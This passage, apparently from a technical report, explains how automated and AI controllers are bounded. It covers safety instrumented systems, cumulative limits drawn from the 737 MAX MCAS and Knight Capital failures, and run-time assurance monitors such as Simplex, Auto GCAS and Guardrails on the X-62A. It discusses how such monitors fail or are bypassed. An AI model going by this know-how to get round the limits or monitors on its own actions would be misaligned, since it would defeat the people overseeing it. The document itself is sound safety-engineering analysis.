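
A short bypass can undo much of the benefit of reliable equipment. If staff bypass a function for 48 hours a year without providing other protection, it is unavailable for 48 / 8,760 = 0.0055 of the time. That more than doubles the example device's PFD, from 0.0044 to about 0.0099.

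The 2003 edition therefore requires designers to specify how staff will clear each bypass. If the only device that can perform a function fails, the company must either put the process in a safe state or repair the device within a set time. During the repair, it must add other measures that reduce risk at least as much as the SIS normally would. Practice at Buncefield fell well short of this. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until July. Another busy petrol tank operated for at least nine months without a switch.

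False trips reduce production and can also be dangerous. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that actions that are safe individually can create a new hazard when they happen together, for example if many vessels release gas into the same flare system. It requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips for the SIS.

Voting can reduce false trips with little loss of safety. Suppose each sensor wrongly reads high once in ten years. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, there will be a false trip about every five years. Two-out-of-three voting prevents nearly all of these unless the sensors share a fault. With the failure rates used earlier and a 5% common-cause share, it raises the sensors' PFD only from 0.00024 to 0.00029.

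Frequent false trips also give staff a reason to bypass the SIS, much as false activations might lead F-16 pilots to switch off their ground-collision avoidance system. Reducing false trips can therefore make the plant safer as well as more productive.

### Where AI fits

CISA's December 2025 guidance describes where plants use or might use AI. Some local controllers run small predictive models to detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. At the site level, models predict when equipment needs maintenance and make recommendations to operators. Large language models are mostly found in business networks, where they may work with data exported from the plant.

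The guidance, which is voluntary, advises against letting large language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can give operators plausible but false information. It is less clear about small predictive models, since helping to maintain a safe state is close to what a safety function does.

Its section on failsafe mechanisms advises companies to ensure that AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations. Adding AI to a plant creates new ways for it to fail, so companies should add these to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends setting performance and safety thresholds at which the plant reverts to systems without AI.

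Standards for AI in safety functions are at an early stage. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT systems, and that AI may not meet the strict requirements for safety certification. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, and they have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440. TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product against it.

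If an AI ran the process and a separate conventional SIS could trip the process, the number of accidents would still depend on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI caused the fuel tank's overfilling fault twice a year instead of once in five years, the expected number of fires would rise tenfold, to 0.0001 a year, even if the SIS worked as designed. A company that replaced its controller would therefore have to repeat the layer-of-protection analysis.

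AI could also weaken an SIS without any connection to it. Predictive maintenance is one of the main uses of AI that CISA describes. If a company followed a model's incorrect recommendation to test its shutdown valves every two years instead of every year, the PFD of each valve would double.

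## Limits on each command and limits on the total

A trip in a process plant responds to a measured condition such as pressure, regardless of how many commands produced it. Many other limits check commands one at a time, so a controller can stay within the limit on every command and still do great damage by repeating the command.

Suppose a limiter caps the size of each command at c. After n commands in the same direction, the total can reach n × c. A cumulative limiter instead keeps a running total T and permits the next command u only if T + u stays within a fixed bound B.

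```
Limit on each command:   permit u if |u| ≤ c        largest total after n commands: n × c
Cumulative limit:        permit u if |T + u| ≤ B    largest total after n commands: B
```

If each command is limited to 2 units, the total can reach 6 after three commands and 100 after fifty. Limiting how often the controller may act slows this growth but does not stop it. With a cumulative limit of 5, the total never exceeds 5, although the controller can still send commands that bring it back towards zero. A cumulative limit alone would allow all 5 units in a single command, so engineers often need both kinds of limit.

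### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail, and the elevator runs along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator with the control column. They trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, even a full pull on the column can't hold the nose up.

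The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel too light at high angles of attack. As the FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft's return to service, Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second when the angle of attack passed a threshold.

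Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. After the change, a full activation took about nine seconds instead of two.

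The limit on MCAS applied to each activation separately, and each activation moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position. Pilots normally corrected the trim with switches, and releasing those switches reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. A pilot who left the switches alone would have faced only one activation.

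SCSC, a UK association for engineers who work on safety-critical systems, explains that the trim indicator reads about 5 units in level flight and 0 at full nose-down. A unit is about one degree. Two full activations, separated by a tap of the trim switch, could therefore take the stabiliser from level trim almost to the end of its travel.

### Why Boeing thought repetition was harmless

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, attributes this judgment to their assumption that pilots would trim out each unwanted movement. satcom.guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes an international review that found this assumption consistent with FAA guidance on flight tests.

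The reasoning is valid if the assumption is true. Suppose each activation adds 2.5 degrees and the pilot removes all of it before the next. The stabiliser is then never more than 2.5 degrees out of trim. But if the pilot removes only a share s of each activation, the remainders add up, and the greatest error during activation n is:

2.5 + (n − 1) × (1 − s) × 2.5 degrees

| Share of each activation trimmed out | 2nd activation | 4th activation | 6th activation |
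|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5° | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| 90% | 2.75° | 3.25° | 3.75° |
| 80% | 3° | 4° | 5° (full nose-down) |
| 50% | 3.75° | Full nose-down | Full nose-down |

The aircraft did not limit the total stabiliser movement from repeated activations, so the pilot had to. A pilot who reversed 80% of the movement each time would run out of stabiliser travel by the sixth activation.

Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved 0.81 degrees. The company had evidence against this assumption from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

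The tests behind Boeing's safety assessment were milder than the failures the final design could produce. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, says Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after it raised the limit. KNKT found that the tests never covered an unwanted movement of the full 2.5 degrees. They also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that the pilots did not simulate repeated activations.

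Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", based on the effect of a single activation. That classification did not require a detailed analysis of how faults could combine, and it allowed MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing also had a warning about the MAX in June 2016, when a test pilot noticed MCAS working against the pilot's own trimming. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. Those at a meeting two days later concluded that a faulty sensor reading did not justify a redesign.

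### Three flights with a faulty sensor

In October 2018 mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated repeatedly and the crew trimmed against it. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and landed safely.

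A different crew flew the aircraft the following morning as flight 610. According to the NTSB, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming back each time, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much trimming it needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the error built up. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for short periods. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

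Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after far fewer activations, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain countered only part of the first MCAS activation and all of the second, so the remaining error from the first was still there. The crew then appear to have used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where it was, so they had to keep pulling on the column. From the flight data, the electric trim appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

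Like a kill switch in a securities market, the cutout switches did nothing about the total that had already built up.

### The redesign

Boeing's new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. This comparison would have caught the faults on all three flights.

MCAS now activates once when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, and cannot activate again until the angle has fallen well below it. If the pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and can then use only what remains of the original command. Its nose-down commands therefore cannot total more than 2.5 degrees per activation, however often the pilot trims.

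To guard against repeated activations, a further check compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the value so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this check ever to be needed, but it is the most direct cumulative limit of the three changes because it measures the stabiliser's actual position. A total of past commands can be wrong if the software misses some of them or resets the total too early.

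The redesign also reduces the crew's role. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by NASA and aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, recommended designs that remove hazards and rely as little as possible on pilot action. The FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

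### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program failed to keep track of how many shares it had traded. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to the firm's order router, which divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If restarted after that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

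In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders with this flag reached the missed server. In 45 minutes they produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would not have helped. Knight had a price cap that stopped an order from going more than 9.5% beyond the best price available when the router received the order. The cap did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, the router could have kept trading any stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%.

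The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total positions, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, a working firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to positions.

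Knight relied on staff to watch a monitor of its positions. The monitor gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account held positions from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While trading continued, its technicians removed the new code from the seven servers working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

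The counter had been part of the program it was supposed to stop, so one change to the program disabled it. The SEC points out that Knight had no separate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Each customer's order provides a cumulative limit. If the customer wants 1,000 shares, the router should buy no more than 1,000. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

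### What the two cases have in common

| | 737 MAX | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covered | Stabiliser movement in each activation | Price of each order, with an exception for these 212 |
| What accumulated | Nose-down trim | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions |
| What reset the count | The pilot releasing the trim switch | Nothing; Power Peg no longer had a count |
| Who was supposed to step in | Pilots, after every activation | Staff watching a monitor |
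| What remained once the commands stopped | A stabiliser out of trim, on the Ethiopian flight | The positions, and the loss on them |

Both companies relied on people to keep the total under control. On the Lion Air flights, the pilots had to make a correction roughly every 18 seconds. One crew kept up until they found the cutout switches, and the next crew did so until the captain handed over control. Knight's staff could not have corrected 1,500 trades a second and could only have shut the router down.

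The lack of cumulative limits was only one cause. A second sensor could have prevented both crashes, and the SEC thinks a simple check by a second technician could have prevented Knight's losses. But a company has to anticipate a fault to prevent it with safeguards like these. A cumulative limit would have contained the damage even if nobody had thought of a miscalibrated sensor or a forgotten server.

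### Choosing what to count and when to start again

One mistake designers can make with a cumulative limit is to add up the wrong quantity. A limit on the stabiliser should use the net total, because nose-up and nose-down movements cancel. For Knight, subtracting the short positions from the purchases would have given only $350 million, about 5% of the $6.65 billion at risk. But a limit on total trading would also block the trades needed to undo a mistake. Knight needed a limit on the combined size of its positions, without offsetting one stock against another.

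The count also has to cover every route to the actuator, since eight servers with separate $100 million limits could together have reached $800 million.

The safety of a limit on the total depends on its reference point, the condition from which counting starts. Suppose pilots can handle a stabiliser 4 degrees out of trim, and the limiter allows 2.5 degrees of movement from the reference position. If the stabiliser is already 2 degrees out of trim when the limiter records that position, the error can reach 4.5 degrees without exceeding the limit.

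The rule for resetting the count matters just as much. The redesigned 737 MAX software takes a new reference position after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold. This still relies on the aircraft being back in trim by then, but that is much more likely after five minutes than after the original design's five seconds. The original MCAS shows that letting someone else's routine action reset the count can be as dangerous as letting the controller reset it.

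Many limits reset on a schedule. If a trading program may lose at most $10 million per calendar day, it can lose $10 million just before midnight and another $10 million just after. A rolling window prevents this by limiting losses over any 24-hour period.

### Why a daily budget does not limit the total

Even a rolling window does not set a fixed limit on the total a controller can command over time. A daily budget of B permits a total of D × B after D days, the same formula as for a cap on each command, with days in place of commands. A controller that uses its full budget every day will eventually exceed any total the designers want to rule out.

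| Daily budget | Day on which the total passes $100 million | Day on which it passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 11 | 101 |
| $1 million | 101 | 1,001 |
| $100,000 | 1,001 | 10,001 (after 27 years) |

A smaller budget gives people more time to notice, provided somebody is tracking the long-run total. A limit over a longer period also helps. With a yearly limit of $200 million as well as the daily limit of $10 million, the total would not pass $1 billion until the sixth year.

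A daily budget can be enough when the effects fade. Suppose a factory may release 10 kilograms of a chemical into a lake each day, and between releases the lake breaks down 20% of the chemical in it. The amount in the lake levels off at 10 / 0.2 = 50 kilograms, because at that point the lake removes 10 kilograms a day. If the chemical never breaks down, the lake holds 3,650 kilograms after a year. Financial losses and published secrets build up in the same way because they don't fade with time.

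When effects are lasting, only a limit on the total that never resets can bound them permanently. But ordinary work also counts toward that limit. A trading program that needs to take on $4 million of new, permanent exposure a day would reach a $1 billion lifetime limit in 250 days, even if it never made a mistake. Somebody then has to decide whether to allow another billion. If approval becomes routine, the total can again grow without limit, so the approver has to examine what the program did with the last billion. That takes far more work than clicking "OK", as Citigroup's trader did.

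## Run-time assurance for learned controllers

Enforcing a cumulative limit requires only a running total, but keeping an aircraft above the ground requires predicting which maneuvers it can still make. Run-time assurance makes this prediction many times a second. It lets an untrusted controller act while a trusted one could still recover, and corrects or replaces the untrusted controller's commands before recovery becomes impossible.

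The method suits learned controllers such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from an engineer's rules. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) points out that showing an autonomous controller to be safe by conventional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

### The Simplex architecture

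The Simplex architecture, which Sha pioneered, has four parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, a monitor that tracks the system's state, and a switching rule that determines which controller's command reaches the actuator.

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall and sends a command every 0.1 seconds. The fallback is to brake at 8 metres per second squared. When the car is moving at 20 metres per second, one cycle might go as follows.

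1. The network proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared.
2. The monitor predicts the result. In 0.1 seconds the car would travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second.
3. The monitor calculates the distance the fallback would then need to stop the car, which is 20.3² / (2 × 8) = 25.8 metres.
4. If the wall is at least 27.8 metres away, the switching rule passes the network's command. If not, the fallback brakes.

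The monitor only checks whether the fallback could still stop the car after the proposed command. It uses no information about how the network chose that command.

### Invariant sets

A set of states is invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set, and runs under that controller, never leaves it. In symbols, with x(t) for the state at time t and S for the set:

```
if x(0) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0
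```

The car's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. If the fallback brakes at a, the invariant set is:

```
S = { (d, v) : d ≥ v² / (2a) }
```

Under full braking, each metre the car travels reduces both its distance to the wall, d, and its stopping distance, v²/(2a), by one metre. The margin h = d − v²/(2a) therefore stays constant, and the car stops h metres from the wall. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is smaller than the set of states in which the car has not yet crashed, because it excludes those in which the car can no longer stop in time.

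Few aircraft manoeuvres have such a simple formula. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the alternative of simulating the fallback from the current state for the next T seconds. The state is safe if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits throughout and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be invariant, such as a safe circling pattern. Simulation works well in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

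### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The longest record comes from Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. It simulates a single fallback manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, and begins it when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer.

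The designers wanted to avoid interrupting pilots who were already about to pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the designers concluded that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

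*AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. This is the developer's estimate, but the individual saves are strong evidence that the system works, especially those in which the pilot was unconscious. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading it.

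Auto GCAS addresses an unusually easy problem, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance. Mid-air collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses, and in 2017 AFRL flight-tested a system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions. The algorithms worked, but the Air Force could not put the system into service because it had no suitable data link for sharing positions between aircraft.

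### Barrier functions and blending

Switching between controllers can be abrupt, and near a limit the system may switch back and forth. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, chosen so that some available command can always keep h from going negative. The limiter requires:

```
dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0
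```

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge but prevents it from falling at the edge. Of all the commands that meet this condition, the limiter passes on the one closest to the command the controller proposed.

For a minimum altitude, let h be the height above the floor and α(h) = 0.1h, with time in seconds. The aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but only 20 feet per second at 200 feet. This simple version assumes the aircraft can change its rate of descent instantly. A real design has to subtract the height needed to pull up, as in the car example.

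*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* says such filters avoid the rapid switching of Simplex designs. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that small fluctuations near the edge can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. The filter may also have to solve a difficult optimisation problem within each control cycle.

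Blending avoids the optimisation by taking a weighted average of two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this approach in a system called Guardrails:

```
k = (1 − L) × pilot's command + L × backup command
L = exp(−b × max(0, h))
```

The margin h is the smallest that a simulation of the backup manoeuvre predicts. The constant b sets how close to the limit the backup takes over. Suppose b is 0.01 per foot, the pilot commands 0.2 g to push the nose down, and the backup commands 1.5 g to pull up. With a margin of 100 feet, L = exp(−1) = 0.37, so the aircraft receives 0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 1.5 = 0.68 g.

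| Predicted margin | Backup's share, L | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.01 | 0.21 g |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 0.68 g |
| 20 feet | 0.82 | 1.26 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1.5 g |

Blending two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If a controller steers left around a post and the backup steers right, averaging the two commands with equal weights sends the vehicle straight at the post. Jäger and colleagues list this kind of cancellation among the reasons blended designs are hard to verify. Guardrails' mathematical guarantee still holds because the backup takes complete control once the margin reaches zero, when the backup manoeuvre can only just keep the aircraft within its limits.

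### The Guardrails flights

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. The position limit was a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

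Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, and describe these kinds of test.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both held, with mild bouncing near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
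| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about 5° nose down | The aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up; both held |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Fence and floor held; the load slightly exceeded its limit |

The load limit was a simple clamp on the command and did not use the blend. The designers had assumed the load would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way. A slightly lower clamp would have left room for the overshoot.

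The blend caused the bouncing because, near the floor, control shifted rapidly between the pilot, who was pushing down, and the backup, which was pulling up. Giving the backup more weight would have reduced the bouncing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot some control. In the altitude test, L never reached 1. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor, which restricted some flying that would have been safe.

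In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails did not limit. Its model of the aircraft left out changes in airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. An aircraft can therefore stay within every limit in the software while approaching a danger that the software does not measure.

The results are encouraging for a first trial, especially because the pilot was trying to make the system fail. But 14 successes cannot establish a very low failure rate. If each test independently had a 19% chance of failing, all 14 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding. Singletary also runs a company that develops this technology commercially.

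A human flew all the tests, although Singletary and colleagues also intend Guardrails for AI pilots. The mathematics does not depend on who issues the commands, but a program might change its commands faster than a person can, which could expose more differences between the real aircraft and the model.

### AI agents on the X-62A

AI agents had already flown the X-62A under other limits. AFRL reports 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. In some, an agent fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and in others it practised dogfighting against simulated aircraft.

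DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the dogfighting programme, which made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024) and progressed to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

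Hobbs and colleagues describe how the X-62A confines an experimental controller to a smaller envelope than the F-16's own, which leaves room to recover. If the aircraft leaves that envelope, automatic safety trips turn off the experimental controller and restore the F-16's normal handling. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time.

These protections made it practical to change the agents quickly. An official told AFRL that engineers could revise an agent using data from one flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

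The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence about how the agents behaved but weaker evidence about the protections, because a limit is only tested when a controller reaches it. The Guardrails pilot tested the protections harder by deliberately flying at the limits.

The agents have since taken on more realistic tasks. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. These agents received target data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft, whereas earlier tests had used simulated data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems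 Upgrades* says a parallel programme in April 2026 tested safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking user-set limits.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* links the intercepts to the planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will manoeuvre on their own under direction from crewed fighters. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft will have no safety pilot, so their automatic protections will have to do more than the X-62A's did.

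### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave a learned controller direct authority over industrial equipment in 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system Google and DeepMind built in 2016 only recommended ways to save energy. Operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found its recommendations too much work to carry out.

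In the 2018 system, thousands of sensors send readings to the cloud every five minutes, according to 9to5Google. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system selects the actions that use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints.

MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* describes two checks on each action. The cloud software checks it against constraints the operators defined, and the data centre's own control system then checks it against a separate list. The local check can still block a bad instruction if the cloud software fails, but neither check will block an unsafe action if both lists omit the relevant constraint.

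Such checks are much easier to run in cooling than in air combat, because the five minutes between rounds of readings leave the local system plenty of time to check each action.

### Loosening over-cautious limits

A limiter that intervenes too early wastes much of the controller's ability. Recent research tries to make limiters less cautious without weakening their guarantees.

One reason a system has to switch to its fallback early is that engineers have proved the fallback can recover from only part of the region where it actually can. Jäger and colleagues divide the calculation of this region into many smaller cases before the robot runs, such as different ranges of path curvature. They then combine the results that apply to the robot's current situation. They also provide several fallback controllers, because one may be able to recover where another cannot.

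The design was tested in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, where it protected a path-following controller trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The timing shows that a less cautious check can be fast, although following a path is much simpler than driving in traffic.

Perception errors are harder to handle, because the fallback cannot avoid an obstacle that the system has not detected. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, adds a simple lidar detector, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y, at distance x, satisfies y ≥ kx + b. For example, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres, the detector is guaranteed to find a half-metre obstacle only within 20 metres. To stop within that distance, a car that brakes at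 8 metres per second squared must stay below about 64 kilometres an hour, and must go slower still if it needs time to react.

Perception Simplex stops the car whenever the neural network misses an obstacle that the detector flags as dangerous. Because the detector has no information about where the lanes are, the car also stops for harmless objects beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the detector use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

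They compared the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs of each.

| Design | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Crashed every time | Finished every route |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped every time | Finished 1 of 10 routes |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped every time | Finished 7 of 10 routes |

In another simulator, the planner received information about the obstacle and could propose a new route before the car had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer still checked the new route, so the planner's second attempt did not need to be trusted.

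Using the network's lane estimate makes the safety layer less effective when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error directly causes an accident 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle would cause one 50% of the time without a safety layer, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. Under Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the chance of an accident when both fail is 20% with Perception Simplex, 36% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with the network alone.

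Bansal and colleagues regard this as acceptable because neither design guarantees safety if lane detection fails. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both detectors use the same cameras and lidar, so a single cause could disable both. The study also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles do not move, which excludes many dangerous driving situations.

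### A route to approval

Run-time assurance could make learned controllers easier to approve, because the developer would verify the monitor, the fallback and the switching rule instead of having to prove to the regulator that the neural network itself is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* links this approach to ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. In another approach, the monitor simulates each recovery before relying on it and keeps the last safe one in reserve, so the fallback does not need to be verified in advance.

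ASTM F3269 also covers aircraft with several recovery functions, such as those for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two of these may activate at once and command opposite manoeuvres. Researchers are still studying how best to combine them, so approving each function separately would not be enough.

Existing certification rules could block some of the newer designs. Bansal and colleagues say that the main software safety standards for cars and aircraft bar a safety layer from using unverifiable output from machine learning. Synergistic Simplex uses lane estimates of this kind in its safety layer. Its proof sets out conditions under which this might be safe, but a developer would still have to persuade a regulator that real systems meet them.

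*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large general-purpose models to interpret scenes and suggest plans, but not to control the machine directly. A Simplex layer would supervise the learned controller. The paper lists certifying a system over its whole life as an open challenge, since the model, its training data and its surroundings may all change after approval.

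### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the machine, so its reliability depends on the model's accuracy. Guardrails ignored wind, for example. Suppose an aircraft flies straight at a geofence at 200 metres per second and turns away at a bank angle of 60°. In still air, it takes 18.5 seconds to turn parallel to the fence and gets about 2,350 metres closer in that time. A 20-metre-per-second wind towards the fence would carry it another 370 metres, so a limiter that left no margin for wind would let it cross.

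Designers can instead prove that the safe set stays invariant for every disturbance up to a stated size. The set becomes smaller, so the limiter intervenes earlier, and the guarantee still fails if the wind is stronger than they assumed.

The guarantee also requires the limiter to have accurate data about the machine's state. Auto GCAS checks the systems that supply its data and does not activate if one has failed, because a false attitude reading could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. Errors may be harder to notice when the data comes from learned perception. Zheng and colleagues point out that errors in interpreting a scene carry over into the description of the world that the safety checks use. They recommend that the perception software report "unknown" when its interpretation is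 uncertain, so that the safety layer can respond to the uncertainty.

Finally, the fallback has to be possible from the system's current state. Auto GCAS does not activate when the aircraft is too slow for its recovery manoeuvre, and a Simplex monitor can't keep a car from hitting the wall if the car is already too close when the monitor is switched on. The fallback also has to avoid other hazards while enforcing the limit that triggered it. Guardrails' level turn kept the X-62A away from the geofence, but the software had no minimum distance from other aircraft, so the turn could have put the X-62A in the path of one.

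## Which harms by an AI controller can be expressed as limits

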